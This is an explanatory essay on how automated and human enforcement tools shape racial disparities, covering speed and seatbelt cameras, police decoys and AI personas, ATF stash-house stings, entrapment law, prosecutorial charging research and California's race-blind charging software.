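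Location has the opposite effect with speed cameras, which issue fewer tickets per passing vehicle in majority-Latino areas. These cameras operate near schools and parks, and only while the school or park is open. School cameras run for fewer hours than park cameras and issue far fewer tickets, and they make up 71 per cent of the speed cameras in majority-Latino areas, compared with 41 per cent across the city. The choice between a school and a park affected who was fined, and it could have done so without anyone considering race.

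The role of road design is more disputed. ProPublica's report discussed how the built environment might encourage speeding, since a wide, open road can feel safe well above its speed limit. Streetsblog Chicago's *Data* (2022) disputes that road width causes the racial disparity in speed-camera tickets. If road design does explain some of the disparity, rebuilding the road could reduce both speeding and fines, whereas a camera leaves the design unchanged.

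Sutton and Tilahun estimated that 101 speed cameras reduced nearby fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 per cent over three years, or 36 crashes. But about 30 per cent of the sites showed no improvement, and there was little relationship between how many tickets a camera issued and how much safer it made the road. The city could therefore move or remove some cameras that issue many tickets without giving up much safety. The study recommended moving or removing ineffective cameras and publishing how the city chooses sites.

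### From photograph to fine in Queensland

Newer cameras can detect offences that previously only an officer could spot. In the Australian state of Queensland, cameras photograph people in passing cars to find drivers using a phone or occupants not wearing a seatbelt properly. The state's transport department has used the system, built by Acusensus, since July 2021. Image-recognition software flags possible offences in the photographs, and people review the flags before the state issues any fines.

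iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, which cites an official audit, reports 114,000 fines and states that the software reduces the cases people need to review by 98 per cent. At that rate, reviewers would see about 20,000 of every million photographs. No police force could station enough officers at the roadside to do the same job.

Most of the selection therefore happens before a person sees anything. If the software is worse at spotting a dark seatbelt against dark clothes, for example, it will miss some offenders without reviewers knowing. Checking a random sample of the unflagged photographs would reveal this, and would be much less intrusive than checking unflagged private messages.

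Human review can correct mistaken flags, but it also brings back discretion that speed cameras largely remove. A speed camera needs only a speed and a number plate, whereas a seatbelt camera has to photograph the people in the car, so a reviewer may see their race. A reviewer who gives a white driver the benefit of the doubt over a blurred object but fines a Black driver is acting much like the Florida officers who discounted tickets. Hiding faces during review would help, as would comparing how often reviewers reject flags for different groups.

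The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the department had controls for accuracy, privacy and fairness in its camera system, including human review and monitoring of the outside company that manages it. But the auditors criticised the department because it had still not done a dedicated assessment of the system's ethical risks a year after state policy began to require one. They also wanted it to check whether its existing controls were complete and effective. They did not find that the cameras were unfair to any group.

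### When police make fewer stops

Cameras don't take away an officer's power to stop a car. Chicago installed most of its speed cameras in 2013 and 2014, and its police nearly tripled their traffic stops between 2016 and 2023. Levinson proposes automating the enforcement of plate, registration and equipment rules as well, which would remove the stated reason for over half of those stops. Automating it would also mean fewer searches and violent confrontations at the roadside. But a camera that caught every expired registration could send poor households many more fines, and Chicago's late fees would make those fines larger.

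A city can also tell officers to make fewer stops for minor violations. *Re-prioritizing traffic stops to reduce motor vehicle crash outcomes and racial disparities* describes the conventional defence of traffic stops, which is that they deter both dangerous driving and other crime. In Nashville, researchers from the Open Policing Project found that traffic stops had no immediate or long-term effect on crime, and that police stopped Black drivers more often than white drivers, particularly for violations such as broken tail lights and expired registration tags. After the study's release, police cut traffic stops by roughly 75 per cent and saw no associated rise in serious crime, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Open Policing Project*.

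One city's experience can't rule out a small effect on crime, because other things may have changed at the same time. But if the stops had been preventing much serious crime, a cut of that size should have led to a noticeable increase.

The effect of such a cut on the racial gap depends on which stops police give up. Suppose officers make 100 stops for dangerous driving per 1,000 drivers in each group, plus 200 stops for minor defects per 1,000 Black drivers and 100 per 1,000 white drivers. Black drivers are then stopped 1.5 times as often as white drivers. Cutting every kind of stop by 75 per cent leaves that ratio unchanged. Similarly, when New York cut back stop-and-frisk, the racial shares of stops stayed almost the same. Ending only the stops for minor defects lowers the ratio to 1, and officers can still stop every dangerous driver they stopped before.

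## Whom do decoys reach, and when may police use one?

A decoy agent is a false persona, run by an officer or by software, that waits for or invites an offence. Unlike a speed camera, it takes part in the offence it records. The number of leads it produces depends on where police place it, whom it approaches and how strongly it encourages them to offend.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, and 1 per cent of each group would accept a single online offer of stolen goods. Police send the offer to 2,000 people in A and 8,000 in B. They get 20 leads from A and 80 from B, although the two groups are equally easy to tempt. If the decoy then repeats the offer until 3 per cent of recipients have accepted, the leads rise to 60 and 240. The ratio between the groups stays the same, but 200 more people have committed an offence that they first turned down. Running a speed camera for longer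 also produces more recorded offences, but without persuading anyone to commit them.

### Sweetie

In 2013 the Dutch children's charity Terre des Hommes spent ten weeks in online chat rooms posing as Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipina girl operated by people. A reporter for the BBC's *Computer-generated 'Sweetie' catches online predators* watched a researcher log on as Sweetie, and men approached within seconds. Around 20,000 men contacted her and 1,000 of them offered her money for sexual acts, according to PBS's *Computer-generated child used to catch 1,000 online predators* (2013).

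The charity identified these 1,000 men partly from their Skype and social media profiles and gave their details to the police. The BBC reported that 254 were in the United States, 110 in the United Kingdom and 103 in India. These figures can't show which countries have the most offenders, because they depend on which chat rooms the researchers chose and how easily they could trace each man.

Far fewer men faced any penalty. In October 2014, an Australian became the first person convicted. Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) lists arrests in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Poland. The list doesn't include the United States or India, where more than a third of the identified men lived, but it may be incomplete because national police forces don't routinely tell the researchers what they did with the names. Only one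 of the known arrests was based on the chats alone. In most cases, the chats led police to search the man's home, and they arrested him for possessing abuse images. Sweetie was therefore most useful for finding people who had already committed other offences.

One obstacle to prosecution was that no real child was involved. Lawyers from Leiden and Tilburg found that 13 of the 18 countries they examined could punish a man who tried to have webcam sex with a virtual child he believed to be real.

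The charity later built an automated version, a chatbot that could talk to men in several chat rooms at once, day and night. The charity extended the project to Cambodia, Nepal and Kenya, but changed its approach in 2022. Terre des Hommes now says its undercover research conflicted with its ethical standards and focused on detecting abusers instead of protecting victims.

Chatbots can also be used to try to prevent offences without gathering leads. On Pornhub in the UK, searches for sexual images of children triggered a warning and a chatbot that pointed people towards help. An independent review found that 82 per cent of users who saw the warning did not appear to search for such images again, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children*. Some may have searched on another site instead.

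### Officers with AI pictures, and personas run by software

In most of the AI decoys known to have led to arrests, an officer writes the messages, as with the first Sweetie, rather than a chatbot. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a case from September 2026. An officer in an FBI task force opened an account on Taimi, a dating app aimed at queer users, with an AI-generated picture of a teenage-looking boy and no stated age. A man messaged the account and asked how old the boy was. The officer answered 15, and the man carried on and arranged to meet. Police identified him with the help of face recognition, tracked his car with number-plate cameras and arrested him when he arrived.

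Other officers alter their own appearance. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that police in Connecticut use "age regression" software to pose as minors, and Cole describes the arrest of a man who had solicited an officer made to look 14 on video. AI makes these officers' pictures more convincing without exposing a real child, but an officer can still hold only a few conversations at a time.

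Where officers place such a profile strongly affects whom they arrest. A decoy on a queer dating app will mostly meet gay and bisexual men, and if police put decoys there more often than on other apps, these men will run a higher risk of arrest for the same conduct. One case can't show whether police do this. A platform's software may also determine who sees the decoy. New Mexico alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Snapchat had recommended an investigator's fake child account to accounts with names such as "child.rape".

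Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, automates the conversation as well. The company advertises "lifelike virtual agents" that engage suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reports that the intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "radicalized" political activists and "college protesters". Pinal County in Arizona signed a $360,000 contract, using a state grant meant for preventing human trafficking. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI personas go undercover for cops online* reports that the contract covered up to 50 personas. If the county used them all, each would cost $7,200, a small fraction of an officer's salary.

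Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. Pinal County's sheriff reported none after six months of use, although investigators were following a lead in an arson case (Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*). By contrast, an undercover operation against online predators in Stamford, Connecticut, produced more than two dozen arrests over most of a year (CBS News' *Stamford, Conn., police say undercover sting operation against internet predators*). Police interest in automated personas has continued. In August 2026, KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* described a company offering them to departments across the country.

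Overwatch's personas have led to no known arrests, so it is unclear which groups they lead police to pursue. But some are designed to reach particular groups. One is a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks the Sanaani dialect of Arabic. Hardly anyone outside one ethnic community would have a long conversation with that persona, however neutral its wording.

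### The fake stash-house robberies

The closest evidence on race comes from operations with human decoys. From 2006 to 2013, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) staged fake robberies in the Chicago area. An undercover agent posed as a drug courier with a grudge against his employers and asked the target to help rob the house where they stored their cocaine. The target had to find a crew and bring guns. Neither the house nor the cocaine existed, and agents arrested the crew when it assembled.

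The bureau relied on paid or cooperating informants to find its targets. In *United States v. Brown* (2018), Chief Judge Rubén Castillo wrote that most informants had legal problems and tended to be Black or Hispanic. Agents told them to spread word of the robbery among friends and associates. Some informants said they had picked people they met on the street.

In one Chicago operation, the informant had already bought more than 20 guns from the target. The target recruited two men, who recruited two more, one of them a cousin, so the bureau's choice of one target produced five defendants. Other targets looked much less dangerous. Siegler and Admussen (2021), in *Discovering Racial Discrimination by the Police*, describe Leslie Mayfield, who had moved to the suburbs to escape the city's violence and found a job there. A co-worker who was secretly an informant kept pressing him to join a robbery.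 Mayfield resisted at first, but then borrowed money from the informant to repair his car and felt he had little choice.

Agents also decided how serious the offence would be, whereas a speed camera only records how fast a driver was going. They described at least 20 kilograms of cocaine to one crew and eight to ten to another. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of ten years for conspiring to distribute five kilograms or more, so the amount an agent invented could add years to a prison term.

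Nationally, USA TODAY's *Investigation* (2014) found that 579 of 635 defendants in such stings, or 91 per cent, belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. That share was far above the share among people arrested for violent crimes in big cities, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows ATF's Bogus Stash House Stings Target Poor Minorities* (2017).

A separate ATF sting in Albuquerque, which targeted drug and gun crime, had a similar result. According to NM Political Report's *Feds sting ensnared many ABQ blacks, not worst of the worst* (2017), 28 of the 103 defendants were Black, in a city where 3.3 per cent of residents were Black. Other defendants are a more informative comparison than residents, and Black people made up about 5 per cent of those charged with drug and gun crimes in New Mexico's federal court over ten years, against 27 per cent of those caught in the sting. The bureau had used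 five informants, three of them African American. If informants mostly approach people they know, the choice of informants largely determines who the defendants are.

### Which people could the bureau have picked?

Between 2006 and 2013, the Chicago stings led to 24 cases with 94 defendants. Both sides accepted the figures for race, but their experts disagreed about whom to compare the defendants with. The defence's expert, Jeffrey Fagan, had also analysed New York's street stops. *Report of Jeffrey Fagan, Ph.D* (Fagan, 2016) compared the defendants with 292,442 people from eight counties who had a conviction for violence, drugs or firearms. The government's expert, the law professor Max Schanzenbach, preferred to compare them with people whose records more closely resembled the planned crime. The figures for the district's adults come from Castillo's opinion.

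| | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the district | 18% | 11% |
| Fagan's comparison group | 55% | 17% |
| People convicted of armed robbery | 72% | 16% |
| People arrested for home invasion with a firearm | 75% | 12% |
| Stash-house defendants | 79% | 10% |

Fagan identified Hispanic defendants by surname, which misclassified three of them as white. With those three errors corrected, only eight of the 94 defendants were white, including one of the 57 charged from 2011 onwards.

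Fagan calculated that the chance of drawing so many Black defendants at random from the comparison group was below 0.1 per cent. Schanzenbach objected that the bureau had chosen only one or more initial targets in each case, and that those men had brought in the rest of the 94 defendants from among their friends and relatives, who were likely to be of the same race. Castillo agreed. Agents had not met 32 of the defendants until the day of the arrest, and the FBI had started two of the cases. Castillo said it would have been strong evidence of discrimination if agents had repeatedly turned away white recruits, but the record showed no instance of this.

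A rough calculation shows that the choice of comparison group matters more than the number of independent choices. Suppose each of the 24 cases had one initial target, and 19 of those targets were Black, the same share as among all the defendants. (The real share among initial targets was somewhat lower.) If the bureau had picked 24 people at random from Fagan's comparison group, the chance of getting at least 19 Black targets would have been about one in 80, which is low but far higher than Fagan's figure. If it had picked them from people arrested for armed home invasion, the chance would have been 44 per cent.

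Fagan's group was probably too broad. It gave people from LaSalle County, which is 95 per cent white and nearly 100 miles from Chicago, the same weight as people from the neighbourhoods where the stings took place. It also included people whose only conviction was in 2000.

Yet armed home invaders may be too narrow a comparison group. Of the 94 defendants, 65 had no conviction for the violent crimes listed in the bureau's manual, 37 had never been arrested for one, and 19 had no convictions at all. The bureau also let agents rely on what targets told them about past crimes, and some of the men described earlier robberies on tape. But if the bureau was willing to recruit people without a violent record, it must also have been able to recruit white people without one.

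Neither comparison group explains why the bureau worked where it did. One of the two operations before Castillo was part of a federal "surge" into Chicago neighbourhoods with a lot of violent crime, a reason unrelated to race. The defence lawyers' view was that sending informants into Black neighbourhoods guaranteed large numbers of Black defendants, according to a New Yorker passage in the University of Chicago Law School's *FCJC's Fake Stash-House "Criminal Class Action" Case Highlighted in The New Yorker*. The surge may have had a good reason and still produced a disparity that a different choice of place would have changed.

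Castillo called the figures "deeply troubling" but reluctantly refused to dismiss the charges, because the defendants hadn't proved either discriminatory effect or purpose. The cases still ended more mildly than they began. Prosecutors dropped the drug conspiracy charges against 27 of 33 suspects and kept the robbery and weapons charges, which carry lighter sentences, according to ABA Journal's *Chicago US attorney drops most serious stash-house sting charges against 27 defendants*. Alison Siegler, whose University of Chicago law clinic led the challenge, also reported on the blog *Sentencing Law and Policy* what the clinic considered victories at sentencing.

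### When police may offer the opportunity

Entrapment law limits how police may use decoys, but the limits vary widely between countries. American federal courts ask whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was predisposed to commit it. Offering an opportunity doesn't count as inducement, but repeated pressure or an appeal to friendship or need may. Once there is some evidence of inducement, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was willing to commit the crime before agents made contact.

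The leading case is *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines with photographs of naked boys while they were still legal. After Congress changed the law, two federal agencies wrote to him for 26 months in the name of five invented organisations and a pen pal. When he finally ordered an illegal magazine, agents arrested him. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by five votes to four, because prosecutors hadn't shown that Jacobson was willing to break the law before the letters began. The Court added that someone who promptly accepts a simple offer is unlikely to have a defence.

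Mayfield benefited from the same doctrine. The trial judge had barred him from arguing entrapment, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear about the informant's persistence and the loan, and ordered a new trial.

American police generally don't need any suspicion about a person before a decoy makes an offer. In deciding whether a defendant was entrapped, courts consider what happened to that defendant, not how many other people the police approached or what those people had in common. Showing that the decoy approached only Black people therefore doesn't help the entrapment defense of someone who was quick to accept. That complaint requires the much harder kind of legal claim that failed in Chicago.

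Canadian police may offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime only if they reasonably suspect that the person is already involved in crime, or that crime of that kind is happening in a well-defined place. Even then, they may not induce the offence. If they break these rules, the judge halts the prosecution, even if the person is guilty.

In *R. v. Ahmad* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada applied these rules to two men whose phone numbers police had received in tips about drug dealing. The court held that an unverified tip wasn't enough to justify an offer to buy, but that an officer could form a reasonable suspicion during the call. One man's replies suggested dealing before the officer asked for drugs, so the court upheld his conviction. In the other case, the officer asked for drugs before forming a reasonable suspicion, so the court halted the prosecution.

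The court also said that a phone number or website can count as a place if police define it narrowly enough. Judges should consider how many people the operation affects, how much privacy those people expect, and whether racial profiling or stereotypes influenced the choice of place. The entrapment test therefore covers where police put a decoy, which the test in the United States does not.

*R. v. Ramelson* (2022) shows how the rule applies to online advertisements. Police in York Region, near Toronto, posted escort advertisements on the website Backpage. After a man agreed to pay for sex, an officer told him the girl was under 18. The operation led to 104 arrests in four years. The court unanimously held that the operation wasn't entrapment, because police reasonably suspected that people were buying sex from children through the section of the site where the advertisements ran. The judges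 considered what people did in that section, not just how many visited it.

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether police investigated in an "essentially passive" way. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers asked a man with no criminal record to sell them heroin. He had none at home and had to get it from someone else. The officers had no good reason to suspect him of dealing, and nothing suggested that he would have committed the offence without them. The court ruled that his trial was unfair. Sweetie's operators followed a similar rule. She could not approach men or encourage online sex with anyone who wasn't already asking for it.

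Suppose software sends a message offering stolen phones to 10,000 people in a city, chosen without any suspicion, and police prosecute everyone who immediately accepts. In an American federal court, most of the defendants would probably have no entrapment defence. In Canada, the prosecutions would probably fail, because police suspected nobody in particular and a whole city isn't a well-defined place. The Strasbourg court would probably also object, because police initiated the contact. The man in the Taimi case contacted the decoy himself and continued after hearing the decoy's stated age, so police would have a reasonable argument in all three systems, though in Canada they would still have to justify choosing that app.

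These rules do little to restrict a persona that only listens. If a "college protester" persona befriends activists and reports what they say without offering them a chance to commit a crime, it has not induced an offence. Objections to that use have to rest on privacy or free speech.

### Would a uniform script be fairer?

Software should be fairer than an informant with a grudge or a favourite target, because it can use the same opening words with everyone and keep a complete record of what it wrote. But the stash-house operations already had a standard script, and agents recorded their meetings with the crews. The defendants in one case argued that an agent had shown a preference for Black robbers by saying that nobody could connect him with them. Castillo compared recordings from other operations and found that the agent had said almost the same thing to a mostly white crew and a Hispanic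 one. This was good evidence that his words weren't aimed at one race, yet nearly four-fifths of the defendants were Black. Much of the selection had happened earlier, when informants decided whom to talk to. One target was said to have first raised the idea of a robbery in a conversation that wasn't recorded.

A decoy based on a language model may not be uniform either. It tailors each reply to what the other person has just said, so it could press harder on someone who hesitates, or misread a dialect and treat a joke as consent. Two agencies wrote to Jacobson for over two years, whereas software could do the same to thousands of people with little extra effort. Police could limit the number of offers and stop the conversation after a refusal, which would make both the wording and the pressure more equal.

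Even when a decoy puts equal pressure on everyone it talks to, police still have to decide which replies to pursue. Sweetie's operators identified 1,000 people from about 20,000 contacts, and national police forces then chose which of those people to pursue. If detectives follow up the people who are easiest to identify, careful offenders will escape. If they start with people who have a police record, they will reproduce any inequality in earlier policing.

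The strongest argument for software is that it can record the people who refuse. The Chicago experts had to guess who might have taken part in a robbery because nobody had listed everyone the informants approached. With such a list, an auditor could separate the part of a gap that comes from people's willingness from the part that comes from whom police approach. In the stolen goods example, the list would show that 1 per cent of each group accepted the first offer and that police had approached four times as many people in B. The equal acceptance rates would rule out a difference in willingness among the people approached, and the police would have to explain their choice of whom to approach.

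That requires the agency to keep the list and let an outsider see it. The journalist Jason Koebler reports in *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* that the county rejected his request for the training materials and other guidance on Overwatch.

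## Do prosecutors widen or narrow the gap when they choose cases?

A decoy's chat log can justify an arrest, but in most serious American cases a prosecutor then decides whether to charge the person, and with which crime. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, give the example of a burglary in which police find a gun in the car the burglar arrived in. A prosecutor can add five years to the sentence by alleging that the burglary was a crime of violence and that the defendant carried a firearm during it. A lenient prosecutor may "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

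Those five years are a mandatory minimum, a sentence that judges normally can't go below. About 97 per cent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so most defendants never test the charge at trial and instead bargain from whatever the prosecutor chose first. In Rehavi and Starr's data, the main charge stayed the same in about 85 per cent of cases.

Federal prosecutors charged about 98 per cent of the people in those data, so most of the selection happened before the cases reached them. If software helped police send ten times as many cases to the same number of prosecutors, the prosecutors would have to decline most of the cases. Any unequal treatment by prosecutors would then affect who faces a charge, as well as how severe the charge is.

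### Mandatory minimums and 280 grams of crack

Rehavi and Starr followed 36,659 male US citizens from arrest to sentence. The men had been arrested for violent, property, weapons or public-order offences and referred to federal prosecutors between 2006 and 2008. The study compared Black and white men in the same federal district who had the same arrest offence and similar criminal histories, ages and education. Prosecutors charged 97.6 per cent of Black men and 97.9 per cent of white men. But they brought charges with a mandatory minimum against 12.4 per cent of Black men, compared with 7.5 per cent of similar white men. Black men's sentences were also almost 10 per cent longer, and the decision to bring a mandatory-minimum charge could explain more than half of that difference.

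An arrest offence is only a rough measure of what someone did, so one group's conduct might have been more serious than the recorded offence suggests. Rehavi and Starr checked this by accounting for details in the written descriptions of the arrests, such as guns or child victims, and the sentencing gap hardly changed. If officers tend to record a more serious offence when the suspect is Black, the study would understate the disparity, because it assumes the recorded offence is accurate.

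*Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) relies less on the arrest record. In 2010, Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280 grams. Before the change, about 0.5 per cent of crack cases involved between 280 and 290 grams. Afterwards, that share rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic offenders and by 1.4 points for white offenders.

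Prosecutors can influence the recorded amount because the court counts all the drugs a defendant was responsible for, including drugs that police never seized. An informant's testimony or the sales of a whole group of dealers can raise the total. The cluster at 280 grams resembles the Florida tickets for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, except that the Florida officers used their discretion to lower the penalty.

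Tuttle found no change in drug seizures or drug use that would explain the cluster. Before 2010, recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical for the two groups, which suggests they were dealing in similar quantities. About 20 to 30 per cent of prosecutors accounted for the increase. In 2013 the Supreme Court required stronger proof of facts that trigger a mandatory minimum. The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams in prosecutors' case data fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–2016.

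The data after 2010 included only 544 white offenders, but a gap as large as the observed one appeared in six of 500 simulations in which race made no difference. Tuttle also found that the gap was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. That supports prejudice as an explanation, though a statewide measure can't show what any particular prosecutor was thinking.

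Telling prosecutors to bring fewer mandatory-minimum charges may not narrow the sentencing gap. The American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) summarises a study of a federal memo that limited these charges in drug cases. The study found no evidence that the memo changed sentencing disparity. Many of the defendants it could have helped were already getting sentences below the minimum through two exceptions, and the memo didn't affect the sentencing guidelines.

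### Studies that point the other way

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by MacDonald and Raphael of charging in the San Francisco district attorney's office, which found little evidence that prosecutors treated suspects differently because of race. Like Rehavi and Starr, MacDonald and Raphael could adjust only for differences between cases that appeared in the records.

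Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019) avoided that difficulty in *Race and Class* by running an experiment. They asked prosecutors how they would charge a written case, and randomly varied the defendant's race and social class across five versions with otherwise identical facts. They found no evidence of racial bias in the charging decisions. This is strong evidence about how prosecutors respond to a defendant's stated race in a hypothetical file, but weaker evidence about how they behave with real defendants and a full caseload.

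Sloan (2024) used real misdemeanour cases in New York County, which the prosecutors' office assigned at random. According to Tuttle's summary, defendants were more likely to be convicted if their prosecutor was of the opposite race, particularly in property cases. Random assignment makes it unlikely that opposite-race prosecutors had stronger cases.

Sloan's result could hold even if Black and white defendants had the same overall conviction rate. Suppose an office's Black prosecutors handle half of the cases against defendants of each race, and its white prosecutors handle the other half. Both groups of prosecutors convict 50 per cent of defendants of their own race and 56 per cent of the others. Black and white defendants then both have a conviction rate of 53 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the office's totals would find no disparity, even though the prosecutor's race affected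 conviction rates for both groups of defendants.

### How the findings can fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different decisions. Rehavi and Starr also found almost no racial gap in whether prosecutors filed charges. The gap they found was in the use of severe charges, which are available for only some offences.

Prosecutors also differ from one another. *Justice without Sight?*, a law-review article on California's charging law, describes Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 North Carolina cases. The article reports that prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for white defendants who looked similar on paper. If some prosecutors in an office compensate for earlier bias while others add to it, the office's average disparity can be close to zero.

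Researchers may also mean different things by "the effect of race". *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) uses the example of a prosecutor's file that contains the arrestee's race, the place of arrest and any prior record. A researcher can change the race and hold the other two constant, or let them vary as they do between real Black and white arrestees. For the hypothetical agency that pursued only people with a police record, holding the record constant would show no effect of group, while letting it vary would show a fourfold gap. A vignette experiment that changes only the defendant's race can detect only the effect that remains when the other facts are held constant.

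Every charging study also starts with the cases that police chose to send to prosecutors. Arrests of Black people on weak evidence can therefore hide bias by prosecutors, much as biased 911 calls can hide bias by police. The Cato Institute's *Learning About Police Bias* suggests that prosecutors and courts depend heavily on the police account. When North Carolina police began wearing body cameras, between 2014 and 2019, incarceration rates fell by 10.5 per cent for Black people, with no clear change for white people. The footage let prosecutors and defence lawyers check the officer's report.

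### Police adjust to the prosecutor

Police also change what they send according to what prosecutors will accept. Clark (2026), in *Coordinated Justice*, models this as a game. The prosecutor first announces a strict or lenient standard of evidence. Police then decide which kinds of crime to focus on and how much work to put into each case. The prosecutor sees whether each case file is strong or weak, but not how hard the police worked on it.

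A strict prosecutor charges only cases with strong evidence, so extra police work raises the chance of both a charge and a conviction. If a lenient prosecutor charges weak cases too, police have less reason to investigate thoroughly and more reason to pursue a large number of cases. Clark therefore predicts that a stricter standard will lower the share of cases charged without lowering the conviction rate among those charged. Police should also shift towards crimes where strong evidence is easier to gather. By that logic, a strict prosecutor could encourage police to rely more on software, since many of its flags come with a saved conversation or photograph.

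Charging rates are hard to interpret because they depend on which cases police send. Suppose police send a prosecutor 100 cases from group A and 100 from group B. Each group has 60 strong cases, and the prosecutor charges only those. Police then stop sending the weak cases from A but not from B. The prosecutor charges the same people as before, but the charging rate is now 100 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. The prosecutor appears more lenient towards B, but the rates differ because police are subjecting more people in B to weak cases.

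Clark shows that under a lenient standard, two stable patterns can exist with the same official policy. In one, police investigate little and the prosecutor charges almost everything. In the other, police investigate well and the prosecutor rejects weak files. Each side is responding sensibly to the other, so a reform may have no visible effect unless it is large enough to break the pattern.

Clark uses this model to interpret two similar reforms. Larry Krasner in Philadelphia and Chesa Boudin in San Francisco both stopped prioritizing low-level shoplifting cases. Arrest and conviction rates showed no clear break in Philadelphia, whereas enforcement visibly changed in San Francisco. The model offers a plausible reason for the difference, but comparing the two cities doesn't test it, because Boudin took office in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic disrupted crime and policing.

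### What dropping a case does

A prosecutor with too many leads needs to know what happens to people whose cases the office drops. According to Tuttle's summary, Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2023) found that more lenient prosecutors can reduce reoffending. The result concerns marginal misdemeanours, the minor cases that one prosecutor would pursue and another would drop.

A made-up example shows how researchers can isolate these cases. Two prosecutors each receive 100 similar defendants at random. The strict one drops 10 cases and the lenient one drops 30. Over the next two years, 40 of the strict prosecutor's defendants face a new charge, compared with 34 of the lenient one's. If the prosecutors differ only in how many cases they drop, dropping the 20 extra cases prevented six new charges, a reduction of 30 percentage points for those 20 defendants. This estimate doesn't apply to defendants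 whom both prosecutors would have charged.

If prosecution makes minor offenders more likely to reoffend, a group whose cases prosecutors drop less often today will later have more new offences and longer records, which will add to the disparity.

Declining to prosecute large numbers of cases doesn't appear to have caused a large rise in crime. The Cato Institute's *Prosecutorial Reform and Local Crime Rates* reports that the arrival of reform prosecutors did not raise reported property or violent crime by more than 10 per cent, or drug offences by more than 19 per cent. But the researchers largely couldn't separate changes in crime from changes in what police recorded, and officers who expect a prosecutor to drop a case may not record it.

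The effect on disparity is less clear. Clark cites a 2022 study by Mitchell and colleagues in which reform prosecutors reduced racial disparities in charging. The American Society of Criminology (2026) reports less severe outcomes for all defendants in a newer study of two offices, with differences between the two.

### Hiding race from the prosecutor

A California law is meant to keep prosecutors from knowing a suspect's race when they first consider a case. Legislators passed it unanimously in 2022, and it took effect in January 2025. Offices must remove people's names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour from the report. A prosecutor must make an initial decision from this redacted report, then read the full file and make a final one. The office must document any difference between the two decisions (Poggio 2025, *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging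 Faces Test In Calif*).

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe and test bc2, the open-source program they developed for this job. It first converts a police report into text, even if the report is a poor scan. A language model then finds the narrative, which is the officer's account of what happened. Next, the model replaces names and other clues with labels such as "Victim 3", which stay the same throughout so the prosecutor can follow who did what. If the model has changed too much of the remaining text, the program rejects the result and tries again.

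The model has to recognise that "black" may describe a suspect or a jacket, and that "Will" may be a name or a verb. An early version of bc2 sometimes missed police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman.

Prosecutors used bc2 to review at least 119,030 cases in 2025. When the researchers asked California's 58 counties about their practices early that year, 29 were using bc2 and 17 had another solution. Five said they weren't complying, and seven didn't answer.

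Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and tested the program's redactions on 1,067 of them. A second language model searched for anything bc2 had missed, and the researchers used a sample of human judgements to correct that model's errors. Explicit race information, a name or a description of skin colour remained in 3.3 per cent of the narratives. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the team had used the same reports to improve the program.

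The state's list of details to remove also omits location. A local prosecutor may be able to guess a suspect's race from a street, shop or neighbourhood, so bc2 removes these too, along with details such as hairstyle. Walia and colleagues measured how much this helps by training models to tell white from non-white arrestees. A model that guessed at random between one white and one non-white arrestee from the same county would be right half the time.

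| What the model could use | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Everything in the narrative | 82% |
| What remains after the state's required redactions | 70% |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 63% |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

The basic facts are a reasonable baseline, because a prosecutor needs to know the alleged offence to decide on a charge. Relative to that baseline, bc2 removes 43 per cent of the racial information that the state's rules leave in. These figures depend on the redaction working perfectly, and an experienced prosecutor may be better or worse than a model at guessing race.

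### Does it change who is charged?

Redaction may work well without making charging fairer. In Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?*, Chohlas-Wood called its effect on charging decisions "the big open question."

The first pilot, which began in San Francisco in 2019, produced just over 400 race-blind reviews. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared the final charging rates with those in cases that had an ordinary review:

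| Suspects | Race-blind review | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

The researchers found no statistically significant effect of redaction after adjusting for differences between the cases, despite the higher rate for Hispanic suspects. The groups were small and not fully random, since supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review. Earlier records had also shown little racial disparity in the office's charging, so the software had little to correct.

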